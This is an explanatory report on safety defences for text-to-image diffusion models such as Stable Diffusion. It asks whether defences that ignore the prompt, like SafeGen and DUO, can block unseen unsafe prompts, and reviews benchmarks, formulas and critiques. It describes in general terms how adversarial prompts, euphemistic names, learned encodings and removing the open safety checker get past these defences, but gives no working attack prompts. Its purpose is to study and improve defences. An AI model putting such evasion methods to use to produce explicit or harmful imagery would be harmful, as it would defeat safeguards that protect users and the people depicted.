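# Can safety defences that ignore the prompt stop image generators from answering unseen unsafe prompts? The argument and the tests

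## How an image generator works and where a defence can act

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion is the best studied. Its developers published its code and trained weights (the numbers that determine what it draws) in 2022. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that it has generated more than 12 billion images and that most attacks and defences in the research literature use it. Much of the evidence on defences still comes from version 1.4, although developers have since released stronger open models.

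Stable Diffusion learned from about 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs gathered from the web. According to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022), the developers kept images that the dataset's makers had marked as possibly inappropriate. The model can therefore draw nudity and violence, and sometimes does so when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Schramowski and colleagues prompted it with the names of 50 countries, each followed by the word "body". On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan more than 75% did.

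Researchers have built many defences against unsafe images. Some work on the words of the prompt, while others work on the image, and the developers of the second kind say it protects against harmful prompts nobody has seen before. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how an image generator works.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computing time. The model has three parts. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and can expand a latent back into pixels. At a compression factor of 8, a picture 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide. A text encoder called CLIP converts the prompt into lists of numbers, called its encoding. A denoising network uses the encoding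 to produce a latent, which the autoencoder expands into the finished picture.

To train that network, developers take the latent of a real picture, add a known amount of random noise, and have the network predict the noise from the noisy latent and the encoded caption. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise. After enough examples, the network can estimate which part of almost any noisy latent is noise.

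Generation runs this in reverse. The program starts from a latent of random noise, predicts the noise in it, removes a little, and repeats. Each repetition is a denoising step, and a diffusion model may need from 25 to 1,000 of them. The decoder then turns the last latent into pixels in a single pass. A different random start gives a different picture for the same prompt. At any step the program can also subtract all the predicted noise at once to get a rough estimate of the final latent, so the picture can be inspected before it is finished.

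The prompt enters through attention layers. Such a layer lets one set of items draw information from another. Each receiving item supplies a query (Q), and each giving item supplies a key (K) and a value (V). The layer compares queries with keys, turns the matches into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where d is the length of a key. In cross-attention the queries come from the latent and the keys and values from the encoded prompt, so each region of the picture takes up the words that bear on it. In self-attention all three come from the latent, so each region takes up information from other regions, and the wording plays no direct part.

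Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, showed the difference between cross-attention and self-attention in Stable Diffusion. They generated two similar pictures of a car, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Self-attention contributed to the car in both pictures, but cross-attention contributed only when the prompt included the word. The prompt still affects self-attention indirectly, because cross-attention in earlier layers and steps has already changed the latent that self-attention works on.

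One more device makes the picture follow the prompt closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without a condition, by blanking out the condition at random during training. At each denoising step the generator makes both predictions and combines them:

final prediction = e_u + g(e_c − e_u)

Here e_c is the prediction with the prompt, e_u is the prediction without it, and g is the guidance scale, typically 7.5 (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *SafeGen*). With g = 1 the formula gives e_c alone. Larger values exaggerate whatever the prompt changed. For example, if e_u is 0.2 at some point of the latent and e_c is 0.3, the result at g = 7.5 is 0.95. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w)e_c − w·e_u, so g = 1 + w. At the usual setting this is 7.5e_c − 6.5e_u. The prediction without the prompt therefore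 strongly influences every picture, and a defence that alters it affects all requests, whatever their wording.

### Five places for a defence

Suppose a user types a prompt that names a performer in adult films and contains no sexual word.

A defence can first check the prompt with a filter. Operators often build this filter on a small language encoder such as BERT, because it has to run on every request in real time. According to *InGuard* (2026), which describes an Alibaba safety system for newer open models such as Qwen-Image and FLUX, the encoder's small size limits the filter's accuracy, and the filter can only refuse a request, even when correcting it might have been enough. A filter that searches for explicit words lets the performer's name through.

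A defence can act next on the encoding. SAFREE, a method that needs no training, compares the encoded words with a region of the encoding space that represents unsafe concepts. If a word exceeds a threshold, SAFREE moves it away from that region. Its success depends on how well the region covers the harm. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that a single text encoding of "sexual content" loses much of what a defence must cover, because whether an image counts as sexual depends on nakedness, acts and poses, and on where they appear in the picture. The performer's name is a hard case here too. Li and colleagues found that such names lie far from explicit words in Stable Diffusion's encoding.

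The denoising network then goes to work, and a developer may have changed its weights long before the request arrived. Erased Stable Diffusion, the method of Gandikota and colleagues, needs only the name of a concept, such as "nudity". A frozen copy of the network makes the two predictions e_c and e_u for that name. The method then trains a second copy so that, given the name, it predicts

e_u − η(e_c − e_u)

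where η sets the strength. This is the guidance formula with a negative scale: the word now pushes the picture away from what it used to produce. Its known weakness is the prompt that implies the concept without resembling its name. Li and colleagues obtained sexually explicit images from the edited model with such prompts.

Retraining on cleaned data changes the weights, but it takes far more computation and doesn't remove all unsafe content. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit images out of its dataset, and training took 150,000 hours of processor time. Gandikota and colleagues ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts from real users. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

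While the denoising steps run, a defence can steer the half-formed image or stop it. Safe Latent Diffusion, by Schramowski and colleagues, steers it. Its authors wrote a list of twenty unsafe concepts, among them violence, nudity, drug use and cruelty, and the network makes a third prediction, e_s, from that list. The formula becomes

final prediction = e_u + g(e_c − e_u − γ)

where γ is a scaled version of e_s − e_u. The scaling is zero at every point of the latent where the prompt is not pulling towards the listed concepts, which keeps the change small. The correction can also start after a delay, so that the composition of the picture settles first. Its authors suggest four settings of different strength. The list is the weak point: Li and colleagues report that prompts whose encodings differ from the listed concepts still led to erotic images. Detectors that inspect the latent partway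 and halt generation act at the same place without any such list of words, and *InGuard* includes one as a backstop for requests that its prompt classifier and its encoding edit let through.

The last place a defence can act is on the finished image. Stable Diffusion's developers supplied a safety checker, an image classifier that replaces a picture with a black one when it detects sexual content. Its decision does not depend on how the user phrased the request. But anyone who runs the open code can delete the checker, and Schramowski and colleagues found that a public website, lexica.art, apparently produced images that it would have blocked. The checker also runs only after all the computing is done. *Concept Corrector* (2025) points out that it can block a picture but not repair it.

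### Defences that read the prompt and defences that do not

Where a defence acts does not determine whether it depends on text. A text-dependent defence is built from a list of unsafe words or concepts, or works from the prompt's encoding. A prompt-independent defence acts on the image or its internal features and does not read the prompt; some papers call it "text-agnostic" or "image-based". Safe Latent Diffusion acts on the half-formed image but is text-dependent, because it uses a written list to steer that image. SafeGen changes the weights, as Erased Stable Diffusion does, but counts as prompt-independent because it was trained on pictures with the prompt left blank.

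Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) counts as text-dependent in this report because both of its versions start from a word, but it is closer to the defences that ignore the prompt than its critics suggest. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits cases such as an artist's style, where the erasure should take effect when the prompt names the artist. ESD-u changes the other layers, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for nudity because it should work even when the prompt never mentions nudity. Li and colleagues describe ESD as a change to cross-attention, which fits only ESD-x. A score reported for "ESD" therefore means little unless the reader knows which version the researchers ran.

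### What "unseen" can mean

An unseen prompt is one that nobody used to build or tune the defence. This covers three different situations, and a defence may work in one and fail in another.

The mildest kind of unseen prompt uses new wording, such as a synonym, a paraphrase or a misspelling. Text-dependent defences offer some protection here. Li and colleagues observe that erasing "nudity" may also suppress words such as "naked", because CLIP gives related words similar encodings.

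A new prompt family is a larger step. A family is a set of prompts made in the same way, such as those that users posted online, captions that a program wrote for real photographs, or strings that an automated search assembled. Prompts from different families can describe much the same picture but differ in length, grammar and vocabulary. Automated searches often produce adversarial prompts, which look harmless or escape a defence and still yield an unsafe image. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their survey that existing defences do reasonably well against prompts with openly malicious words but worse against adversarial prompts without them.

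An unseen prompt can also involve a kind of harm that the defence was not trained to detect. A checker trained to recognise sexual content can't be expected to stop a picture of a mutilated body, so *InGuard* treats gore and protected cartoon characters as categories that need separate testing or adaptation. Ignoring the prompt doesn't help here, because a defence that has only learned what nudity looks like can't recognise gore, however the user words the request.

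The harmful input may also contain no text. Rombach and colleagues designed latent diffusion to accept other inputs, including maps that mark what belongs in each region of the picture, and later add-ons accept outlines, depth maps and encoded images. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists altered image inputs and altered prompts among the ways to evade a safety checker. A prompt filter has nothing to examine when the harmful input contains no text. A defence that works on the latent or the finished picture can still act, but good results with text prompts do not show that it would succeed.

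### What a guarantee amounts to

Papers on these defences often describe safety as robust or guaranteed, but these claims nearly always rest on a measured rate. *InGuard*, for example, reports a safety rate of 97.9–98.8% across five open models, for pornography, gore and protected characters combined. This rate was measured on the paper's own benchmark and sets no limit on what a prompt outside that benchmark could produce.

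Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, go further and offer proofs. They define C as whether a prompt contains the unwanted concept and X as the resulting image, and they count the concept as erased when X has the same distribution for both values of C. The mutual information I(C; X) is then zero, which means the image carries no information about whether the concept was in the prompt. From this they derive that no rephrased prompt can bring the concept back.

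The conclusion depends on a premise that the authors say is rarely achieved in practice, and they later replace it with a weaker one that allows a small difference between the two distributions. The derivation also wrongly treats the image as depending on the prompt only through C, whereas a real generator responds to every word. Two groups of prompts can produce the same mix of images on average while some prompts within them still produce unsafe images, and attackers look for those prompts. Equal distributions also do not guarantee safe images, since a model that drew nudity equally often for every prompt would satisfy the definition.

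## The argument for blocking images instead of prompts

Two defences from 2024, SafeGen and DUO, rest on much the same case for ignoring the prompt. Li and colleagues developed SafeGen. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, introduced DUO. Both teams changed Stable Diffusion's weights with pictures instead of words, and their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

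1. Nobody can list every wording that leads to a harmful image.
2. Many different wordings lead to similar images.
3. Whatever the wording, the model has to build a harmful image out of its own visual features.
4. A defence that blocks those features therefore also covers wordings nobody has seen.

Li and colleagues support the first premise with phrases that look innocent but carry a sexual meaning, such as performers' names and words with two senses, which they call "difficult to enumerate". Park, Yun and colleagues point to synonyms. A developer who erases "nudity" still has to deal with "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", as well as the invented strings that automated searches produce. They also object that erasure through text makes the model behave as if it can't interpret the request, while the ability to draw the content stays in the weights.

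The premise is true of defences based on lists, but other text-dependent defences can recognise terms that their developers never supplied. A classifier that works on encodings can do this because related words have similar encodings. In one test on Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder, described below, a simple classifier caught 94.5% of unsafe terms that it had not seen in training, though these were plain words and short phrases that nobody had tried to disguise. The premise is therefore strongest for prompts that disguise or only imply what they ask for.

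The second premise, from Li and colleagues, is that nudity "shares high similarity across all images". They argue that removing one visual pattern should therefore be easier than blocking countless phrases. Other researchers found that noise predictions for plain and disguised prompts overlap, which fits this view.

As for the third premise, a harmful image has to exist before anyone can see it, but what happens inside the model is less obvious. Li and colleagues kept a prompt's encoding fixed and altered only the part of the process that runs without the prompt. The pictures changed so much that they no longer matched the request. Changing that vision-only part can therefore spoil a picture despite the prompt's guidance, but the experiment doesn't show that every harmful picture depends on the particular layers a defence edits.

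### The guarantee in symbols

Let H be the set of harmful images, c a prompt, and X the image that the defended model makes from c. The strongest version of the conclusion is then

P(X ∈ H | c) ≤ ε for every prompt c

where ε is some small number and the probability comes from the random starting noise. Unlike the equal distributions that Fu and colleagues require, this limits harmful images directly.

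A bound that holds for every prompt is much stricter than a low average. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) made ten images for each sexual prompt in I2P using FLUX.1 Dev, a newer open model, with no added defence. Automatic classifiers judged 16.5% of the images unsafe. If every prompt had carried that risk, more than 80% of prompts would have produced at least one unsafe image in ten tries. Only 44.6% did, so the risk was concentrated in some of the prompts. Even if a bound of ε = 1% held for every prompt, a user who tried 100 random starts could have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful image.

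Now let B be the region of visual features that the defence blocks. A harmful image can get out because its features lie outside B, or because they lie inside B and the block fails:

P(X ∈ H | c) = P(X ∈ H, features outside B | c) + P(X ∈ H, features inside B | c)

Both terms must be small for every c, and the first is small only if B covers H. Covering most of H is not enough, because the prompt still influences the picture even though the defence ignores it. Suppose B covers 99% of the harmful pictures that people usually request. If some wording reliably produces pictures in the remaining 1%, the first term for that wording is close to 1. Step 4 therefore holds only if B has no gap that a prompt can reach.

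The second term is small only if the block lies on every route to the image. In classifier-free guidance, for example, the prediction made without the prompt drops out of the formula at a guidance scale of 1, so a defence that altered only that prediction would do nothing. SafeGen avoids this problem because it edits self-attention weights used in predictions both with and without the prompt. The block must also cover attacks that don't use ordinary words. Park, Yun and colleagues tested DUO against Concept Inversion, which uses access to the model's weights to supply a learned encoding in place of a word. In their nudity examples, the defended model produced completely corrupted images. They found it hard to block this attack unless the output departed far from a normal picture, and they concede that new attacks may still work.

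The bound also doesn't measure usefulness. A generator that returns a black square for every request satisfies it with ε = 0. A usable defence needs a second bound, which keeps the chance of blocking or spoiling the image below some small δ for every ordinary prompt. Park, Yun and colleagues explain why this is hard when a defence is trained on pictures. A picture of a naked woman in a forest also contains a woman and a forest, and a model that learns to avoid the picture may lose the ability to generate women and forests as well as nudity. They therefore pair each unsafe picture with an almost identical safe one, so that the model learns to remove only what differs. They still expect the model to get worse at generating harmless things that look very similar to the unsafe content.

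These demands pull against each other. Enlarging B closes gaps in coverage, but it also takes in more harmless images.

### Coverage against selectivity in text encodings

Park, Lee and Shim (2026) measured this conflict directly in *Keep It CALM*. Many defences compute one "unsafe" region and apply it to every request, and the authors asked whether such a region can represent harm in general. They used a language model to generate 30 terms for each of seven categories: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder then turned each term into a list of 768 numbers.

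From a set of terms the authors computed the k directions that best capture their encodings. They then measured how much of any group of terms lies along those directions:

Cov(P; U) = average over terms s in P of ‖Uᵀφ(s)‖² / ‖φ(s)‖²

Here φ(s) is the encoding of term s, and the columns of U are the k directions. A coverage of 1 means the directions capture the terms completely.

To test whether coverage extends to a new kind of harm, they left out one category h, fitted the directions to the other six, and computed the held-out transfer ratio:

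HTR(h) = Cov(P_h; U_−h) / Cov(P_−h; U_−h)

P_h contains the terms of the omitted category, P_−h contains the terms of the other six, and U_−h holds the directions fitted to those six. If the directions captured 60% of the six categories and 30% of the omitted one, the ratio would be 0.5. A ratio near 1 would mean the directions cover the omitted category as well as the other six. The authors found that they covered it far less well, and adding directions did not close the gap.

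The ratio probably exaggerates the gap. Its denominator uses the same 180 terms that determined the directions, and 180 directions would capture those perfectly whatever the terms meant. A fairer comparison would also hold out some terms from the six familiar categories.

A separate test avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion. The authors scored how much the directions of two categories overlap, where identical sets score 1 and two random sets would score about 0.01. Pairs of unsafe categories scored 0.028 on average, unrelated harmless categories 0.021, and groups of dog breeds 0.076. In this encoder, unsafe categories such as hate and self-harm therefore overlap, on average, only slightly more than unrelated harmless ones.

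The authors also calculated the effective rank of the terms, which is roughly the number of directions along which they vary:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_j log p_j)

where p_j is the share of the total variation along direction j. If five directions shared the variation equally, the result would be 5. A single category came out at around 22 and all seven together at 187.47. These figures depend heavily on the size of the vocabulary, because 30 terms can vary around their average in at most 29 directions and 210 terms in at most 209. The figures also don't quite fit together. Under this formula the pooled value can't exceed the sum of the seven separate values plus six, or about 160, so the paper may have computed one of them differently. Either way, no handful of directions captures these terms.

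Removing all the unsafe meanings would therefore mean deleting many directions, some of which also carry harmless meanings. The linear classifier that caught 94.5% of unseen unsafe terms was trained to separate unsafe terms from general harmless ones. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of general harmless terms, but 27.0% of harmless terms close to a harm, such as "boxing", "surgery" and "stunt". Deleting the pooled unsafe directions also distorted these nearby terms more than general ones, and deleting more directions increased the distortion. Results were similar with two other text encoders.

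The classifier's success makes the picture of coverage look less bleak. A detector only has to separate harmful from harmless, whereas a defence that removes content has to capture the content itself. The classifier did this quite well on new terms, although the test did not hold out whole categories. The more serious result for detectors is therefore the 27.0% false-alarm rate.

Park, Lee and Shim conclude that a correction should depend on the prompt, which is the opposite of SafeGen's recommendation. Their defence, CALM, compares each prompt with matched pairs of unsafe and harmless terms and corrects only for the categories the prompt touches. In a small test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with three samples of 30 harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time against CALM and 45.6% of the time against a single fixed region of text encodings. Because the comparison was with a region of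 text encodings, the result doesn't show how a defence trained on pictures would have done.

### From text encodings to visual features

The CALM study measured only text encodings and names the denoising network as the next thing to examine, so applying its results to visual features is an inference. Coverage could be easier with images, since twenty synonyms for nudity may lead to much the same picture. But selectivity could be harder, because phrases as different as "surgical incision" and "stab wound" can describe things that look alike.

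A proper test would take a defence built on the visual features of some harms and try it, unchanged, on a harm that its developers had left out. The closest match is SafeDIG, a defence by Xue and colleagues. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the generator's internal activity as a short list of active features. They trained it on six of I2P's categories and treated sexual content as the new harm, then adapted half of the autoencoder to a few examples of sexual content. Their comparison on FLUX.1 Dev includes versions without that adaptation, which come close to the proper test.

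| Where the defence acts | Unsafe images before adaptation | Unsafe images after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Middle layers, which mix text and image | 16.2% | 11.8% |
| Late layers, closest to the finished image | 15.9% | 14.7% |

These are shares of all images made from the sexual prompts, and the undefended model's share was 16.5%. In the middle and late layers, a defence trained on six other harms did almost nothing against sexual content until it received examples of it. The late layers did worst after adaptation, and adapting them also raised the unsafe share across all seven categories from 21.8% to 24.4%. When violence was the new harm instead, the late layers were even less reliable.

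This counts against the idea that defences extend more easily to new harms as their features become more visual. But it is an imperfect test of SafeGen's argument, because SafeDIG learns its features from pairs of safe and harmful prompts, and its middle layers contain text as well as image information. A defence trained only on images might behave differently.

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on selectivity. Its detector, CSTI, reads the generator's internal activity during the early denoising steps. The researchers fitted a separate detector for each generator and each harm, using 144 examples of the harm and 256 harmless ones, so their design doesn't assume that one region covers every harm. On 1,600 harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones, CSTI wrongly stopped 5.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium,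 while a text classifier stopped 38.4%.

Some detectors that act during generation were less selective. Two others that read the half-formed image stopped between 15.8% and 20.4% of the same prompts, while Latent Guard, which examines only the prompt's encoding, stopped 14.2% to 16.4%. CSTI and the other trainable methods had also been given 200 examples from the same collection of near-harmful prompts, so their rates look better than they would on unfamiliar kinds of harmless prompts.

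### Offensive words drawn inside images

Newer generators can draw legible words, which creates a kind of harm that earlier defences did not anticipate. For example, a picture of a panda holding a sign is harmless unless the sign carries a slur. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested how well existing defences handle pictures containing harmful text.

They made images with Stable Diffusion 3, SDXL, FLUX and DeepFloyd IF. One detector designed for unsafe scenes caught 6% to 16% of the images, depending on the generator. Stable Diffusion's own safety filter caught 27% to 46%. Both detectors ignore the prompt, and both missed most of the images because their developers had built them to detect other content. In the terms used above, these images are in H, but most are outside B.

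Software that read the drawn word and passed it to a toxicity classifier did better, at 50% to 91%, though it missed some misspelled words that a person could still read. The same classifier recognised every offensive word when it appeared in the prompt, but that means little because the authors had used it to choose the words. Even so, the result reverses the usual argument for ignoring prompts, because when a user asks for a specific word on a sign, the harm can be easiest to find in the prompt. However, a prompt filter misses words that become offensive only next to a particular picture.

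Erasure methods did poorly too. Kumar and colleagues measured how many letters separate the requested word from the closest string in the image, so a higher number means a less readable word. AURA, a method adapted from language models, added 2.56 letters of error to offensive words and 2.20 to harmless ones. Safe-CLIP, which retrains the text encoder, added 2.87 and 2.65. Both mostly made all lettering worse. Kumar and colleagues also tried Erased Stable Diffusion, but on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which could barely produce readable words even without erasure. All three methods are text-dependent, so these results don't measure SafeGen or DUO.

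The paper's own remedy retrains only the layers that draw text. It uses pairs of images that differ in a single word to teach the model to draw the harmless version when the prompt asks for the offensive one. The remedy was trained on 337 offensive words and tested on 100 others. On Stable Diffusion 3, the error rose by 3.63 letters for offensive words and 2.07 for harmless ones. In a user study, recognition of offensive words fell from 78.7% to 26.6%, while recognition of harmless words fell from 83.4% to 55.4%. The remedy therefore extended to new words, but it also made much ordinary lettering unreadable. Because its training depends on the prompt, it supports targeted retraining more than it supports defences that ignore the prompt.

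### Harms that do not have a fixed look

Other pictures are harmful because of what people can do with them. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 669 requests for such images, including forged records, fake interfaces and diagrams of dangerous procedures. Eleven recent commercial generators refused only 2.45% of the requests on average. Five dedicated safety detectors, working from the image alone, recognised between 1.6% and 44.0% of 500 of the resulting images as harmful.

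When Zhu and colleagues also gave the prompt to one of these detectors, Llama Guard 4, its detection rate rose from 14.6% to 43.0%, so the prompt contained useful evidence. But the images contained most of what a detector needed. When GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, checked each image separately for several harmful uses, it recognised 90.8% without seeing the prompt and raised no false alarms on 200 harmless images of the same types. The dedicated detectors failed largely because their developers had defined harm more narrowly, which better access to images alone would not fix.

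What belongs in H sometimes depends on an operator's policy rather than on how the image looks. The benchmark in *InGuard* treats the cartoon cat Doraemon as a protected character, but it also includes a request for a round blue robot animal without ears, which a defence should allow. The two images may share most of their visual features, so a region wide enough to include every version of Doraemon will probably include some of the permitted look-alikes.

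*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) studies a further difficulty, that individually harmless images can become harmful together. A guarantee about one image at a time doesn't address this. The paper also holds out whole categories of harm for testing, although it tests models that interpret finished images, not features inside a generator. Many vision-language models struggled with the new categories. MiShield-8B, the paper's own model trained on sets of images, had the best overall accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the measure for unsafe sets. Some models that interpret images can therefore generalise to unfamiliar harms, even if the simpler features that many defences use can't.

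### Is nudity an easier case?

Defenders of SafeGen can answer much of this by pointing out that it is meant to remove only sexually explicit imagery. If H contains only exposed nudity, the variety among seven kinds of harm no longer matters. Bodies have a recognisable appearance, whereas violence can appear as blood, a weapon or a frightened face, and hate may depend on a symbol whose meaning changes with its setting.

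Several findings support this reply. DUO's developers found violence harder to remove than nudity. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how unsafe training images affect generators, suggests cleaning the training data more aggressively for visually concrete harms and adding changes to the text encoder for harms that depend on context. Li, Wu and colleagues detected nudity slightly more often than violence (96.5% against 92.5% on average across five generators), though the two figures come from different sets of prompts.

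Not all the evidence agrees. *Going PLACES* (2026) gathered images that participants in the Global South had judged harmful and ran them through ShieldGemma 2, an image-safety classifier. The classifier caught violent or graphic images most easily and sexually explicit ones least easily. The participants may have used a broader definition of "explicit" than the classifier's, but any developer who has to define H faces the same disagreement. Even this category may not form one compact visual pattern, since sexual content includes more than nudity.

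The reply is reasonable for the kind of exposed nudity a defence has learned from, but much weaker for sexual content in general. Even with that kind of nudity, a defence may miss images that look similar to those it learned from. In their user study, Li and colleagues found that existing safety filters missed 23.8% of the adversarial prompts and explicit images they should have stopped, and they attributed this to detectors that generalise poorly.

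## Removing unsafe imagery from the model's weights

Anyone who runs an open generator can delete its image filter. SafeGen and DUO are harder to remove because they change the generator's weights. SafeGen trains Stable Diffusion 1.4 to replace nudity with a mosaic, while DUO trains the same model to favour a safe version of a picture over an unsafe one.

### SafeGen: from nudity to mosaic

Li and colleagues start with 100 triplets of images. Each contains a pornographic photograph, a copy of it with a thick mosaic over the nudity, and an unrelated everyday photograph. A neural network applies the mosaic, with each block 1/25 of the picture's width and height. The everyday photographs come from a collection of pictures of people, because an edit aimed at naked bodies could easily damage the model's ability to draw bodies in general.

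The autoencoder compresses the images into latents, and the program adds noise to them, using the same noise for the nude picture and its mosaic copy. The network then predicts the noise with an empty prompt, so the cross-attention layers have no wording to pass on. Training changes only the matrices that produce queries, keys and values in the self-attention layers.

For the everyday photograph, the loss is the usual one in diffusion training:

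L_p = ‖ε̂(z_b) − ε_b‖²

Here z_b is the photograph's noisy latent, ε_b is the added noise, and ε̂ is the network's prediction. Keeping this loss low preserves the ability to draw harmless pictures. For the nude photograph, the network gets a different target:

L_m = ‖ε̂(z_n) − (ε_n + n − m)‖²

where n is the clean latent of the nude picture and m that of its mosaic copy. The network must predict the noise plus everything that distinguishes the nude picture from the mosaic one, so it learns to remove nudity as if it were noise. For example, suppose that at one point of the latent the nude picture has the value 0.8, the mosaic copy 0.3 and the noise 0.4. The noisy value is 1.2 and the target is 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.9. Subtracting the target leaves 0.3, the value in the mosaic copy.

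These formulas show one denoising step, whereas the paper sums over all the steps. The paper's derivation also assumes that noise is simply added to the picture, but Stable Diffusion also shrinks the picture's values as it adds noise. An exact correction would therefore vary with the noise level, from close to zero at the start of generation, when the latent is nearly all noise, to large towards the end.

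Training minimises 0.1·L_m + 0.9·L_p over 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues tried other weights, using prompts from an automated search to measure nudity removal and ordinary captions to measure the effect on harmless pictures:

| Weight of L_m | Weight of L_p | Nudity removal rate | LPIPS, harmless pictures (lower is better) | CLIP score, harmless pictures (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
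| 0.1 | 0.9 | 99.0% | 0.789 | 24.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 97.6% | 0.792 | 24.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 99.0% | 0.814 | 24.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 93.7% | 0.822 | 24.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 98.6% | 0.839 | 23.87 |

LPIPS measures how different a picture looks from a reference photograph, and the CLIP score measures how well it matches its caption. The figures do not show nudity removal improving as the mosaic loss gets more weight, although Li and colleagues write that it tends to. Differences of a few points mean little, because they made only one image per prompt here and SafeGen on its own scored 92.8% on the same kind of prompts in another of their experiments. Harmless pictures do get steadily worse as the weight rises. The case for 0.1 and 0.9 is therefore that a small weight on the mosaic loss already removes most nudity and does the least damage to harmless pictures.

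The choice of training pictures also made little difference. Li and colleagues repeated the edit with five random selections of 100 triplets. They tested the models on prompts that a program had written as captions for pornographic images. The original model's images contained 4,533 exposed body parts, while those from each of the five edited models contained between 27 and 32. But all five selections came from the same collections, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen after training on a different kind of sexual image.

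When a prompt leads towards nudity, a model edited with SafeGen typically produces something blurred or covered in mosaic. Erased Stable Diffusion and Safe Latent Diffusion often clothe the person instead and keep the rest of the scene. SafeGen can also obscure harmless nudity, such as a sculpture. Li and colleagues report that adding sculptures and men in beach shorts to the harmless examples reduced this problem, so what the model obscures depends partly on which harmless pictures the developer supplies.

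### What guidance does to the edit

Li and colleagues attribute the protection to e_u, the prediction made without the prompt. They say SafeGen makes e_u safe and doesn't interfere with e_c, the prediction made with the prompt. They suggest adding a text-dependent method such as Safe Latent Diffusion to cover e_c. The arithmetic of classifier-free guidance suggests a different explanation, though the calculation below is this report's analysis of their method and not one of their findings.

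At the usual guidance scale of 7.5, the final prediction is 7.5e_c − 6.5e_u, so the prediction with the prompt has the larger weight. Let d_c and d_u be the changes that the edit makes to e_c and e_u. The final prediction then changes by

7.5d_c − 6.5d_u

Suppose the edit moved only e_u, by an amount d towards the mosaic. The final prediction would change by −6.5d, which is a large move away from the mosaic. This would probably spoil the picture, as happened when Li and colleagues altered only the process that runs without the prompt, but it wouldn't produce the result that SafeGen was trained to give.

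If the edit moves both predictions by d, the final change is 7.5d − 6.5d = d, so the correction keeps its intended size. SafeGen's protection therefore depends on e_c changing too, which it does because both predictions use the edited layers.

Training with blank text can't ensure that e_c changes by the right amount. With a real prompt, the cross-attention layers feed information about the words into the network, so the edited layers receive inputs unlike those they had in training. If the correction to e_c were less than about 87% (6.5/7.5) of the correction to e_u, the total correction would be negative and guidance would push the picture away from the mosaic. If the correction to e_c were 20% larger than the correction to e_u, the total correction would be 2.5d.

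One reason to expect a larger correction in e_c is that the latent is mostly noise early in generation, so the prompt may be the only sign that the image will contain nudity. SafeGen's high removal rates also suggest that the correction carries over to the prompts Li and colleagues tried. But the calculation treats each change as a single number, when each is really a grid of thousands of numbers, and the two grids may point in different directions. Comparing d_c and d_u on the same noisy latents, for many different prompts, would test the explanation directly.

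SafeGen's edited layers do not take the prompt as input, but the strength of their effect depends on how the prompt affects the rest of the network. SafeGen therefore does not work entirely independently of the prompt, even though it was trained that way.

### DUO: learning from matched pairs

Park and colleagues think SafeGen's use of obscured pictures could harm the model's general ability to generate images. DUO instead learns from matched pairs of unobscured pictures.

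To make a pair, Stable Diffusion 1.4 first generates an unsafe picture from a one-word prompt. A technique called SDEdit then adds noise up to 75% of the maximum step, which destroys the detail but leaves the rough layout, and removes the noise again while steering away from nakedness and towards clothing. Park and colleagues also tried rewording the prompt and generating a new picture, but this often changed the background and other details, so the two pictures differed in more than nudity.

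NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, checks both pictures in each pair. The program redraws the unsafe picture if NudeNet finds no nudity in it, and the safe one if NudeNet finds some. Park and colleagues made 256 pairs this way. In a test with 1 to 1,024 pairs, the defence improved as the number of pairs rose to about 64 and changed little after that.

DUO's training loss contains no prompt, but language still affects the training because one word determined which unsafe pictures the model learned from. This might be why adding more pairs stopped helping, since further pictures from the same word may show little new. The test of the finished defence also used NudeNet, so both training and testing could miss nudity that NudeNet fails to detect.

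DUO trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the existing ones. Park and colleagues leave the cross-attention layers untrained to reduce the dependence on text. Like SafeGen, DUO relies on its edit carrying over to the prediction made with the prompt.

The training method comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which developers use to make language models favour some answers over others. It assumes that each output x has a score r(x), and that the chance of preferring the safe picture x⁺ to the unsafe picture x⁻ is

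σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. DPO takes the score from the model itself:

r(x) = β log(p_θ(x) / p_φ(x)) + constant

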